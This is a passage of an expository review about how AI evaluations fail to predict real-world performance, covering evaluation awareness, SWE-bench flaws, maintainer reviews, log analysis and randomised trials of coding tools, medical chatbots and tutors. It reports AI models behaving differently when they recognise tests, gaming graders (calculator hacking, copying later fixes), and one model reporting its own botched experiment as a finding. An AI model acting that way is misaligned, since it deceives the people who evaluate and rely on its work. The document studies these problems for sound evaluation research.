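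*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found a similar pattern in Qwen3-32B, an open model, on a set of safety prompts. The model was 24 to 46 percentage points more likely to comply when its reasoning described a prompt as a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it described the prompt as a test of its boundaries. A single rate of "awareness" would combine these two groups of replies despite their very different compliance rates.

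This could also reconcile the null result with *WARP* and peralice. If telling agents only that they are being evaluated leads some to guess the right objective and others the wrong one, the two effects may cancel out on average. The purpose is easier to guess in a test with hostile web pages. The line peralice added was already a large hint, because it stated that the benchmark measured behaviour.

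#### Whether the two sets of situations are comparable

The gap between an agent's success rates in evaluation and production is a more reliable measure of the effect of test awareness when the cases are more closely matched. Two warnings can call for the same decision and still differ in difficulty, and people who write evaluations have good reason to choose difficult ones. Suppose an agent handles 95% of clear warnings and 70% of ambiguous ones correctly, in both real use and evaluation. If 20% of the warnings in real use are ambiguous and 80% of those in the evaluation are, its success rates will be 90% in real use and 75% in the evaluation. The 15-point gap would come entirely from the different mix of warnings, not from the agent's awareness of being tested.

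Grading could add to the gap between tests and real use. An evaluation's designer knows which response is right, but someone grading real work has to infer it from the records and may pass an agent that ignored a warning if nothing visibly went wrong.

The experiment with stated objectives doesn't have this problem, because the tasks stay the same and only the description changes. It is good evidence that a mistaken idea of the objective can lower a score. It doesn't show how much of the original gap such mistakes explain. The evidence linking wrong objectives to larger gaps comes from only six models, which also differ in other ways.

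Even so, the study gives reason to doubt that models always behave better in tests than in real use. Developers can't assume that an agent that ignores a warning in a test will behave worse in real use, or that one with a clean test result will behave as well.

### Measuring realism

Developers don't know in advance which direction the error will go, so they can't correct for it with a safety margin in one direction. The people who built a test also can't judge its realism just by looking at it. In *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, whether a model recognized a test depended on how plausible the task was rather than on how realistic the surrounding scenario was. A model could therefore recognize a test with convincing emails and file names because nobody would give an agent that job.

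One practical check is to compare a model's awareness of being tested in each safety test with the same awareness in real traffic. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on another developer's language model, does this for stated awareness. The rates in Beam's safety tests were similar to those on real prompts, except in tests of jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards). In those tests, Beam sometimes remarked that the user was attempting a jailbreak, which the report describes as possibly a useful habit. Discouraging the remark to make such a test seem more realistic would be a mistake.

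Similar rates of recognition don't prove similar behaviour, because a model can respond to a cue without mentioning it. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* notes that a model can also mistake a test for real use and still act differently in the actual product, because the test represents the wrong setting. The paper's example is an agent that designs a company's security in the evaluation but has a different security role once in use.

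The replay predicted almost exactly how often GPT-5.4 would say it was being tested, yet it underestimated the model's rate of calculator hacking by a factor of 21, mostly because the replay software differed from the live product. A close match in stated awareness of testing therefore rules out at most one source of error.

The best way to address the concern that models recognise tests is to run the same graders on real traffic after release and compare the results. If a model misbehaves equally often in the test and in use, it matters much less whether it recognised the test. This comparison exposed the error on calculator hacking, and Hsu and Arnesen say OpenAI is starting to track the gap between tests and use for agents in the same way.

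However, the comparison covers only the traffic that a developer is allowed to examine, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that a model might behave well only where it expects someone to check. If that expectation varied between products, good agreement between tests and use in ordinary ChatGPT conversations would be weak evidence about other products.

A developer can run a similar check before release by putting its current model through a new evaluation, much as it can replay that model's conversations. But the candidate model may be better at recognising tests, as newer models generally were in the study by Li and colleagues. It may also respond to tests differently from the current model, as Fable 5.2 did from Fable 5.1.

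## Tests made from real work

Developers often build evaluations from jobs that somebody has already done, because they don't have to invent the tasks and a good answer already exists. SWE-Bench, for example, consists of faults that people had reported in real software. But it leaves out most of the conditions around the original work, and when Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 about conversations from the benchmark, the model classed every one as a test. How well a score predicts performance on the same kind of work outside the test depends on what the developers removed.

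### How a job becomes a test item

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how SWE-bench was built from fault reports in 12 open-source Python projects, each paired with the code change that fixed the fault. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and writes its own change. A program then runs hidden tests on the changed code. Some of these tests failed before the fix and others already passed, but the model's code has to pass them all. In 2024, OpenAI had experts review 1,699 of these problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of coding ability.

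Each stage of this conversion leaves out some of the original work. The builders can use a job only if it is self-contained and they can check the result, which excludes much of what a project's maintainers do, such as deciding which complaints deserve attention. The remaining jobs may also be unusually clear, since tests are easier to write for a well-defined request.

The builders then have to write down the context and can easily miss some of it. One change to SymPy, a mathematics library, fixed three separate faults in the same function. The test item describes only one of them, but its tests check all three, so models often failed after fixing the fault described.

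The original solution becomes the standard for all others. In an item from Pylint, a tool that checks code, the tests require a function named `get_annotation`. The description never mentions that name, so a model that solves the problem but names its function something else will fail.

Automatic marking misses anything the tests don't check, such as whether the code is readable or follows the project's conventions. The model also gets only one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets feedback on a first version and submits a better one.

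Missing context, a single accepted answer and the lack of feedback make a model look worse than it would in real use, while clear tasks and lenient marking make it look better. Reading the test items isn't enough to work out the net effect, which requires comparing the scores with a more realistic judgement of the same work.

### The maintainers' verdict

METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, published such a comparison in March 2026. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the 12 projects: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written code changes as though deciding whether to merge them into the project. The changes covered 95 of the 500 tasks and came from five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Most of the changes had passed SWE-bench's tests. The maintainers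 worked in GitHub, as they normally would, and METR didn't tell them who or what had written each change.

METR also gave the maintainers 47 of the original human changes, all of which the projects had accepted at the time. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. To allow for this inconsistency, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%.

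After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automated score (standard error 2.7). Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. Together, the two gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and satisfied the maintainers on about 23%, or 34% after adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the changes that pass the tests.

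The adjustment is rough. Some maintainers may have recognised a human change that their project had already merged, which would make 68% too high and the adjusted scores too low. But METR also made things easier for the AI by deleting stray debugging files and telling reviewers to ignore missing tests. The models' scores were still roughly half their automated ones under a more lenient standard, which counted a change as successful if the maintainer thought it was at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human changes met that standard.

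#### Why maintainers rejected the changes

The maintainers could reject a change because it didn't fix the fault, broke other code, or was poorly written. The tests were supposed to catch only the first two problems. Maintainers also found changes that had passed every test without properly solving the problem. These were more common with Claude 3.7 Sonnet than with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even though the newer model passed far more tests.

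Claude Opus 4's changes were accepted little more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many of them failed only on code quality, where the older model's had failed the tests. A company could therefore see no improvement in its acceptance rate while the amount of repair work fell considerably. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly on code quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

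#### Whether the gap is growing

There is only weak evidence that the benchmark increasingly overstates progress. The adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated score, but the standard error is 5.5 points. If the analysis includes only models that were the best available at release, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the gap between the two measures appeared to narrow.

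METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems with quality and project standards, and it does not claim that the models have a fundamental limitation. It also points out that the agents had no chance to respond to a reviewer. The newest model it tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is well behind current models, so subtracting 24 points from the score of a model released this autumn would be a mistake.

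METR's *Research Update*, a smaller pilot from August 2025, gives some idea of how much work the rejected changes needed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects and passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its changes and found none that a project could merge as is. They estimated that the four that had passed the tests would each take about 26 minutes to fix, compared with an average of 1.3 hours for a maintainer to do one of the original tasks. These estimates are very rough, but they suggest that a change counted as a complete failure because it can't be merged as is may still save its user time.

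### Tests that reject good answers

Automated marking can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details such as the name `get_annotation`, and in 18.8% they checked for something the description left out, as in the SymPy example.

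That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If a model with no inside knowledge failed all of them, it could score at most about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which left very little room for real improvement.

METR had maintainers review 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found only one task where the tests had rejected a change worth merging. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's finding, because METR used a higher standard. OpenAI's engineers asked whether a working solution could fail, while a maintainer may turn down a working solution because of its style. METR's estimate is also imprecise because it covers only 27 tasks.

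OpenAI's other reason for dropping the benchmark was that models had been trained on the answers. Every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or specific details of the description for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the software's later history. On problems with unfair tests, a model that has memorised the answer has a large advantage over one that has to work from the description.

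OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. OpenAI later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. The best models' scores had nevertheless risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A score that high is possible partly because some broken tasks are too easy. In 9.4% of the tasks, human reviewers judged the main fault to be tests that an incomplete solution could pass.

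OpenAI blames the source of the tasks. People write bug reports and tests to work with one another, often over a long exchange, and these don't always make a fair question for somebody who wasn't involved. OpenAI would prefer experienced developers to write new tasks specifically for testing models. That should make marking fairer, but the tasks would no longer be a sample of real work. A developer who has to write a task that can be marked will probably remove the ambiguity that makes many real tasks difficult.

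Testing on private code is another way to avoid memorised answers. In *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026), Specific Labs uses ten tasks, on matters such as billing and tax, from code it licensed from companies. The best result was 38.8%, for Claude Fable 5.1. The 640 scored attempts cover only those ten tasks, each of which eight set-ups tried eight times.

### Which kinds of work the broader suites include

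Programming is easier to grade than most work, so other test suites have tried to cover more occupations. Their builders disagree about which occupations to include.

OpenAI's GDPval covers a wide range of professions. Experts in each field write the tasks privately, and trained reviewers grade the results. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) object to suites that choose fields by their share of the economy or from a standard list of occupations, and name GDPval as an example. They think AI's effects will be concentrated in a few valuable fields. Their own suite, GDPx, has 206 tasks in 11 such fields, including chip design, law and quantitative trading. It deliberately omits government, real estate and insurance (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026, *GDPx*).

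Each choice suits a different question. Someone studying how AI might affect the whole economy needs tasks from the insurance clerks' work, but an investor looking for AI companies' next large source of revenue may not. Neither suite samples the tasks that people currently give to AI, so researchers can't use either to forecast how often a typical user will be disappointed.

Kan and colleagues say that their tasks are representative because 14 specialist partners helped to make them. Specialists can make tasks realistic, but a lawyer asked to write a good test of legal work will probably choose an interesting, self-contained problem over something routine, such as another email about a missing signature.

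APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, is narrower still, with multi-hour tasks in investment banking, corporate law and management consulting. The Remote Labor Index, by contrast, uses 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and audio. Each project includes the client's brief, the input files and the work a paid professional delivered. Human judges decide whether the AI's version is at least as good as the professional's.

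| Suite | Kind of work | Best published score | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents | Banking, law and consulting | 75.5% | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| Real-SWE | Companies' private code | 38.8% | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects | 15.8% | Claude Fable 5 |
| GDPx | Eleven high-value fields | 12% at launch in November 2026 | best of those tested |

The scores range from 12% to 75.5%, although the models are only months apart. The suites differ in difficulty, kind of work and what counts as success, so no single score shows how well AI does real work. Scores can also become out of date quickly. BusinessGhana's *Are AI agents ready for the workplace* reports that the best model scored 24% on the first version of APEX-Agents. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* lists scores for a revised version, so the rise to 75.5% may not be entirely due to better models.

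#### Marking freelance work

When the Remote Labor Index was released, the best score was 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a rise to 15.8%, but the test conditions had also improved. The newer agents could operate graphical software, had up to 24 hours for each project, and worked with a second agent that criticised their drafts as a demanding client might. This critic replaces some of the feedback that most benchmarks leave out, but it has only the brief to work from, while a real client can explain what they meant or change their mind.

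The index's builders also built an AI judge to automate the marking. It opened the files and compared the two versions, and they adjusted it to match human judges on four earlier models. On two new models, it passed far more projects than the human judges did: 17.9% compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.5, and 18.8% compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8. It still ranked the models much as people did, so it might be useful for comparing them, but not for estimating how much work a client would accept.

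One architectural project asked for a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and realistic pictures made from it. GPT-5.5 produced a crude, misshapen 3D model but used an image generator to make an attractive picture. An automated judge could miss this, because it would have to open the 3D file in the right program and inspect it, which current agents often can't do reliably.

The index also gives reason not to judge a job's difficulty by how long it takes people. Models did no worse on projects that had taken professionals longer. They finished some coding and digital art jobs that would take a person hours, but struggled with quicker ones, such as transcribing music. An employer therefore can't assume that an agent that handles day-long tasks in one field can handle hour-long tasks in another.

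### One organisation's own work

An organisation can test directly whether AI can do its work. The research group Epoch AI did this by giving models tasks that its staff do regularly. The first round used six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

Staff marked the results against a list of what they would expect from a colleague, and a score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand over the task. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest average score, at 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress in *We tried to automate Epoch* that 65% is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work.

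The missing 35% can be the most important part. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but allowed them too few tokens to finish, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. The report might have satisfied many items on the list, but anyone who relied on it would have drawn a false conclusion.

The second round came in November. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had nearly tied on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. However, Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher on Epoch's own tasks than GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 65%. None of the six models met the standard for employees on any task, although two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre.

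The 17-point gap is large, but it comes from a small sample of work. With 11 tasks, as in the first round, a difference of about 60 points on each of three tasks would be enough to produce it. Another employer might find a smaller gap, or the opposite order. Still, the result is good evidence that models that tie on a general index can differ on a particular organisation's work.

Epoch also removes tasks that models have mastered. It dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing such tasks keeps the test useful for tracking progress, but the average then leaves out some of the work AI already does well, so 65% is not the share of Epoch's work that AI could take over.

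Marking by hand is slow, but Epoch had a good reason not to use models as markers. In the November round, the models rated their own output above better work by people.

### Reading the transcripts

A score doesn't show how an agent arrived at its answer. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that testers should also study the logs, which record the agent's instructions, reasoning, actions and results. Testers can then ask whether a success would have been possible outside the test, and whether a failure would also have happened outside it.

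Agents sometimes pass a test by finding an existing solution. Kirgis and colleagues cite coding agents that searched a project's stored history and found a later version of the code with the fault already fixed. In METR's pilot, some agents found the human solution on GitHub, and METR excluded those runs. A company with a new fault has no later version to copy, so these successes are not evidence that the agent could fix it.

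Some failures also result from the test itself. An agent may lack a tool that the finished product would have, run out of time, or give a correct answer that the marking program doesn't accept. These are reasons to repair the test before drawing conclusions about the agent.

#### Flawed tasks in tau-bench

Kirgis and colleagues applied the method to the 50 airline tasks in tau-bench, the customer-service benchmark with simulated customers. They used logs from 13 models and pass^5, which estimates how often an agent would succeed at a task five times in a row. They began with tasks that almost every agent failed, especially those on which better agents did worse. Two models then read the logs and judged whether the agents should have passed, and the researchers checked the tasks themselves.

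Half of the tasks were flawed. In nine, the expected answer contradicted the airline's policy; in eight, the simulated customer's instructions were ambiguous; and in the other eight, the database or the grading contained errors. Without these 25 tasks, the average pass^5 rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, which means the agents averaged about 1.6% on the flawed ones.

Removing tasks that nearly everyone fails will raise any average, so the new figure is only as reliable as the researchers' judgement that the tasks were unfair rather than hard. Another group had already found many of the same problems, which gives that judgement some independent support. Flaws like these may also help explain why people in the study by Zhou, Sun and colleagues thought so many failed tau-bench conversations had gone well.

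#### Behaviour that a score hides

A corrected score can still hide differences that matter to a company. A coding agent that fails because of a small syntax error gets the same zero as one that deletes a whole branch of the project. A tester needs only a few confirmed examples to learn that an agent sometimes deletes things, so the search for them should be as thorough as possible, even if it raises some false alarms. The tester also has to check a sample of the automated labels against human judgements to estimate how often this happens.

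In 13 of the 25 sound airline tasks, the simulated customer presses the agent to break the airline's policy. Kirgis and colleagues used the logs to count how often each agent gave in and granted an improper refund, credit or upgrade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar overall scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in.

An airline that saw only the two models' scores would think them equally good, yet one could cost it far more in undeserved refunds. The difference would grow as customers learned that persistence works, and a fixed set of tasks can't show that growth. The airline can learn about this weakness from the logs, but it would have to look at its own customers' conversations to find out how often they persist.

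## Randomised trials with real users

An airline can learn from its logs that an AI agent gives away too many refunds, but the logs don't show whether customers would have done better by telephone. To find out, the airline has to compare customers who used the agent with similar customers who didn't. If customers choose for themselves, the two groups may differ, because people with simple problems may prefer the chat window while people with complicated ones phone. A randomised trial therefore uses chance to decide which customers get the agent.

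### What random assignment adds

If enough customers take part, the two groups will be much alike in everything except the agent, including things the airline never measured. Any difference in how their problems turn out is then a fair estimate of the agent's effect. The trial also includes real customers' behaviour, such as ignoring the agent's advice or giving up halfway, which simulated customers imitate badly.

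But the lottery covers only the people and tasks that enter it. The average effect over everyone the airline cares about has two parts:

effect in the target = (share that could enter the trial × effect on that share) + (share that could not × effect on that share)

A trial estimates only the first of these two effects. Pragmatic trials keep the second share small by excluding few people, but people can also exclude themselves. If customers who hate chatbots never agree to take part, a larger trial will not show how the agent would treat them. This is the same lack of overlap as with the untested voice calls, so the airline again needs either new evidence or an assumption.

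### METR's programming trials

METR ran two trials of AI coding tools that show how self-exclusion can spoil a well-designed experiment. The first ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks they intended to do on their own projects. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI, and the developer recorded how long it took. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

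Letting developers choose their own tasks made the work more realistic than a fixed exercise. It also let them keep tasks out of the trial, which mattered little until they came to depend on AI.

The second trial began in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first, and covered more than 800 tasks. For the returning developers, AI changed completion times by −18%, with an interval from −38% to +9%. For the new ones, the change was −4%, with an interval from −15% to +9%. Both intervals include zero. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026), Becker, Rush and colleagues called the data an unreliable guide to the current effect of AI tools.

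Their main reason was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to join, and a developer from the first trial felt torn about taking part again because "I really like using AI!" Others joined but held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, as 30% to 50% of developers said they had done in METR's survey. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction.

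#### How withholding biases the estimate

Suppose a developer has ten tasks, each of which would take 10 hours by hand.

| Kind of task | Number | Hours each without AI | Hours each with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6 | 10 | 9 | 10% |
| Well suited to AI | 4 | 10 | 4 | 60% |
| All tasks | 10 | 10 | 7 | 30% |

If the developer submits all ten tasks, the trial will on average show a saving of 30%. If the developer holds back two of the four tasks that suit AI, the apparent saving falls to 22.5%, and if the developer holds back all four, it falls to 10%. Random assignment still works for the tasks that remain. Running the trial with a thousand developers who all held back those four tasks would make the estimate very precise, but it would still be 10%.

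If the developers who refuse to join are the ones who gain most from AI, their absence biases the result in the same direction. METR therefore thinks its estimates probably understate the true speedup. It can't say by how much, because the 30% to 50% of developers who held back work may have held back anything from one task to most of what they do.

The blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, looked for signs of this bias in the tasks that developers did submit. AI reduced the time taken by about 6% overall, by 12% on tasks where the developer had predicted a saving of at least an hour, and by 5% on the others. This fits METR's explanation, since developers seem to have had some idea which tasks AI would speed up. However, TFD chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it gave a larger difference.

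TFD then assumed that half the sample was missing and that the missing half resembled the fastest tasks and developers in the data. This gave a 20% speedup, which TFD presents only as a rough illustration. The missing tasks could lie well outside the observed range. One developer told METR of avoiding tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in 2, a saving of 90%. However, METR's first trial showed that developers' estimates of such savings can be quite wrong.

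#### Problems after assignment

When developers withhold tasks, the comparison remains fair but covers a narrower set of tasks. Some developers also failed to finish tasks after learning that they could not use AI, which makes the comparison unfair. One finished none of their no-AI tasks. To see the effect, suppose a developer has ten no-AI tasks, five that would take 5 hours each and five that would take 15, for an average of 10 hours. Similar tasks average 8 hours with AI, a saving of 20%. If the developer abandons three of the 15-hour tasks, the remaining seven average only 7.9 hours, and the saving disappears from the data.

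Time was also becoming a poor measure of how much AI helped people. Developers who used agents often worked on something else while they waited, so they struggled to report the hours spent on each task. Some wrote more tests or documentation in one condition than in the other. Some took on different work because they had AI, so the hours saved on an old kind of task might be a poor guide to the value of the new work. METR judged these problems less severe than the selection of people and tasks.

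According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the new data suggest that recent models cause "material acceleration". The trial and METR's interviews together make that reading plausible, but the trial's intervals alone would not support it.

#### Comparing two models instead

METR considered several new designs. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would stop developers from withholding individual tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join. Giving everyone the same task would also prevent withholding, but the task might be unlike the developers' usual work.

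METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers set a fixed task and gave every participant an AI model. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program for fine-tuning a model, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup.

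Nobody had to work without AI, which removed the main reason for refusing. But the pilot measures the advantage of one model over another, so it can't replace the estimates from 2025. It also covers a single task with an easily measured result. The speedup might be much larger or smaller than 1.8 across the planning, repairs and correspondence that fill a developer's week.

### Chatbots and medical decisions

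A patient who asks a chatbot for advice has to describe the problem, understand the reply and decide what to do. Someone with a severe headache may not think to mention a stiff neck. The chatbot may then suggest painkillers and rest, even if it would have suspected meningitis from a full description. A test that gives the model a complete written case leaves out the patient's part in the conversation.

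Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested three language models on ten medical scenarios, both alone and with people using them. They recruited 1,298 members of the public, some of whom could consult one of the models, while a control group could not. The models did well alone, but people who used them were no better than the control group at choosing the right kind of care and worse at identifying the relevant conditions.

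The current version of *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) summarises the reasons Bean and colleagues found: people and models exchanged incomplete information, and people had trouble using the models' suggestions. It also mentions a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 doctors diagnosed cases. The language model did well alone, but access to it did not significantly improve the doctors' reasoning compared with conventional resources, so medical training doesn't guarantee that a person will benefit from using a model.

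Bean's participants were real users, but they were making decisions about a scenario rather than their own illness. Someone who is ill can check a rash again, remember last week's fever, or panic, so real patients might get more or less out of a chatbot than these participants did. A trial could settle this by randomly offering the chatbot to people as they seek care, then tracking what treatment they get and how they recover.

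### Three trials of AI tutors

Three trials reported in 2026 reached very different conclusions about AI tutors. *Teaching with Gemini* (Google and Fab AI, 2026) covers 12 government-supported schools in Sierra Leone. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) covers 18 schools in Tennessee that used the practice website Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of a study assistant at the University of Maryland.

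All three give their results in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely students' scores vary. A gain of 0.26 SD would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile.

| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learners | 1,763 pupils aged 13 or older | Pupils aged roughly 11 to 14 who were behind in maths | 2,379 undergraduates in many subjects |
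| Unit of random assignment | Classrooms | Year groups within schools | Instructors |
| Product | Gemini's Guided Learning | Khan Academy with Khanmigo | GPT-4o with course materials |
| Intended use | In pairs, in half of maths lessons, for eight weeks | In daily remedial sessions, over two school years | Whenever students wished, for one term |
| Actual use | 69% of pupils reached 12 hours | 96% tried it, but most seldom wrote to it | About 15% ever used it |
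| Comparison | Usual lessons | Usual remedial lessons, often with other software | Same or similar courses without the assistant |
| Effect | +0.26 SD in maths | +0.06 to +0.08 SD a year in maths | −0.37 SD in final grades, for sections of the same course |

The simple average of the three effects is close to zero, which would be a poor forecast for any of these schools.

#### Pupils, teachers and alternatives

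The first two results are closer than they look. The Sierra Leone estimate has a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.49 SD, which includes the Tennessee figures. The pupils' starting skill also seems to matter. In Sierra Leone, each additional SD of mathematical skill at the start was associated with an extra gain of 0.195 SD. At that rate, a pupil one SD below the average would have gained only about 0.06 SD, much the same as in Tennessee, where everyone in the remedial sessions had fallen behind.

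That agreement may be partly luck, because weak pupils in the two places have little else in common. Qualified teachers are scarce in Sierra Leone, especially in rural areas. In Tennessee, pupils in the comparison group already worked in small groups and often used other maths software, so the same tutor could have added less there even if the pupils had been identical.

Teachers also had different roles. In Sierra Leone, they planned each Gemini lesson, set opening questions, put pupils in pairs and led a discussion afterwards. Classes averaged about 15 hours with Gemini, more than the researchers had asked for. In Tennessee, the sessions were compulsory, but pupils could choose whether to talk to Khanmigo. The typical pupil wrote to it in only 17% of the sessions in which they had made a mistake, and 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

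Oreopoulos and Low found that the gains resembled those from Khan Academy without an AI tutor. The trial compared the whole programme with ordinary remedial teaching, so it is good evidence about the programme but weak evidence about Khanmigo, whose effect they can't separate from Khan Academy's. The trial's registration, *AI-Powered Tutoring*, shows that this design was planned, since giving Khanmigo to everyone in the programme made the programme's total effect easier to detect.

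The Sierra Leone trial has a similar limit. Google and Fab AI gave both groups of teachers the same training, so better training can't explain the gain. But the Gemini lessons also included computers or tablets, work in pairs and a set structure, while the comparison classes continued as usual. Lessons with these features but no AI might have produced some of the gain.

#### A large effect from a tool few students used

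Maryland's trial was a pre-release test. Barshay (2026) reports in *Same researcher, opposite results* that the university's provost asked for it before offering the assistant to all 40,000 students. The trial randomly assigned 15 of 30 instructors to add the assistant to their courses.

The most obvious explanation is the product, because an assistant that gives answers might replace the effort of learning. Oreopoulos and Low cite an earlier trial by Bastani and colleagues, in which school pupils with unrestricted GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse in later exams taken without it. A version limited to tutoring avoided this harm. Khanmigo withholds answers, while Maryland's assistant gave them by default, and only two instructors had it in tutor mode at the end of term. About 74% of students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions.

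Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, raises the serious objection that hardly anyone used the assistant. Only about 15% of the students with access tried it, and about 40% of those had a single session. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, another version of the paper Bartanen criticises, Liu and colleagues put the fall in grades across all courses at 0.29 SD, with fairly weak statistical support (p < 0.10). If using the assistant caused the whole fall, its users must have lost nearly 2 SD on average (0.29 divided by 0.15), enough to take a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 3%.

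Participation on the course website is even harder to explain in this way. It fell by about 0.9 SD, which would mean a loss of about 6 SD per user if only users were affected. So the assistant must have affected students who never opened it, or something else differed between the two groups. For instance, instructors might have changed how they taught or set work. Chance could also explain the difference, since there were thousands of students but only 30 instructors, and one unusually strict marker could affect a whole course.

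The trial is still useful to the university, because it shows that few students will use the assistant if instructors only make it available. It is much weaker evidence that the assistant makes students learn less.

#### Tutors designed by instructors

A fourth trial, from November 2026, found the opposite with university students. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) asked instructors to design AI tools for their own classes, such as practice tutors and role-playing exercises. Some classes got their tools immediately and others a term later. Exam scores rose by 0.26 SD when the researchers weighted each class equally and by 0.32 SD when they weighted each student equally.

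Li, Bray and colleagues credit the instructors' involvement for their result, and contrast it with tools that a university or research team imposes. They may be right, but their trial didn't test this explanation, because no group used an imposed tool. Maryland's instructors could also choose the assistant's materials and mode, although few changed the default. The two trials also differed in subjects, technical support and the outcomes they measured. Li, Bray and colleagues counted only proctored, in-person exams, whereas the Maryland researchers used final grades.

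The people and classes that took part were also a selected group. Instructors had to have taught the course before, have no established use of AI in it, and submit a written proposal, so they were probably keener than the average lecturer. They also had regular meetings, workshops and a platform for building their tools.

Further classes were lost after assignment. The main analysis of learning kept 44 of the trial's 67 class-terms (one class taught for one term). Ten were excluded because students might have been able to use AI in the exam. This rule was sensible, but the researchers had not registered it in advance. Two were excluded because the instructor had not really put the AI into use. One of those instructors had found the AI's answers too inaccurate to give to students and had no time to improve them.

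Any university that asks its staff to build tutors should expect some failures of this kind, so the average benefit across all their classes will be lower than the benefit in classes where staff succeed. Other analyses that kept both classes gave similar estimates. But the lower end of the class-level interval is only 0.02 SD, and different decisions about the other exclusions could have moved it below zero.

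#### Separating the explanations

The learners, teachers, product, amount of use and comparison group all differed between any two of these trials, so four trials can't show which of the five mattered. Comparing heavy and light users within one trial wouldn't isolate the effect of use either, because motivated students tend to both practise and learn more.

When two parts of a programme could each explain a result, researchers can assign them separately. A school might give some classes an AI tutor, some a structured practice routine, some both and some neither. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) studied AI help together with a routine that required students to get three answers right in a row. The routine alone did not improve scores on a later test. Combining it with AI produced the most encouraging results, though they were only marginally significant.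 These results give some support to the idea that the structured lessons in Sierra Leone helped, but they come from a different experiment with different pupils.

### Judging the trials against the 2026 guidelines

In May 2026, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* proposed 33 guidelines for such trials, grouped under five principles. Four of the principles concern whether the outcome measures the right thing, whether the AI caused the difference, where the result applies and whether the statistics support it. The fifth is that others should be able to check the work.

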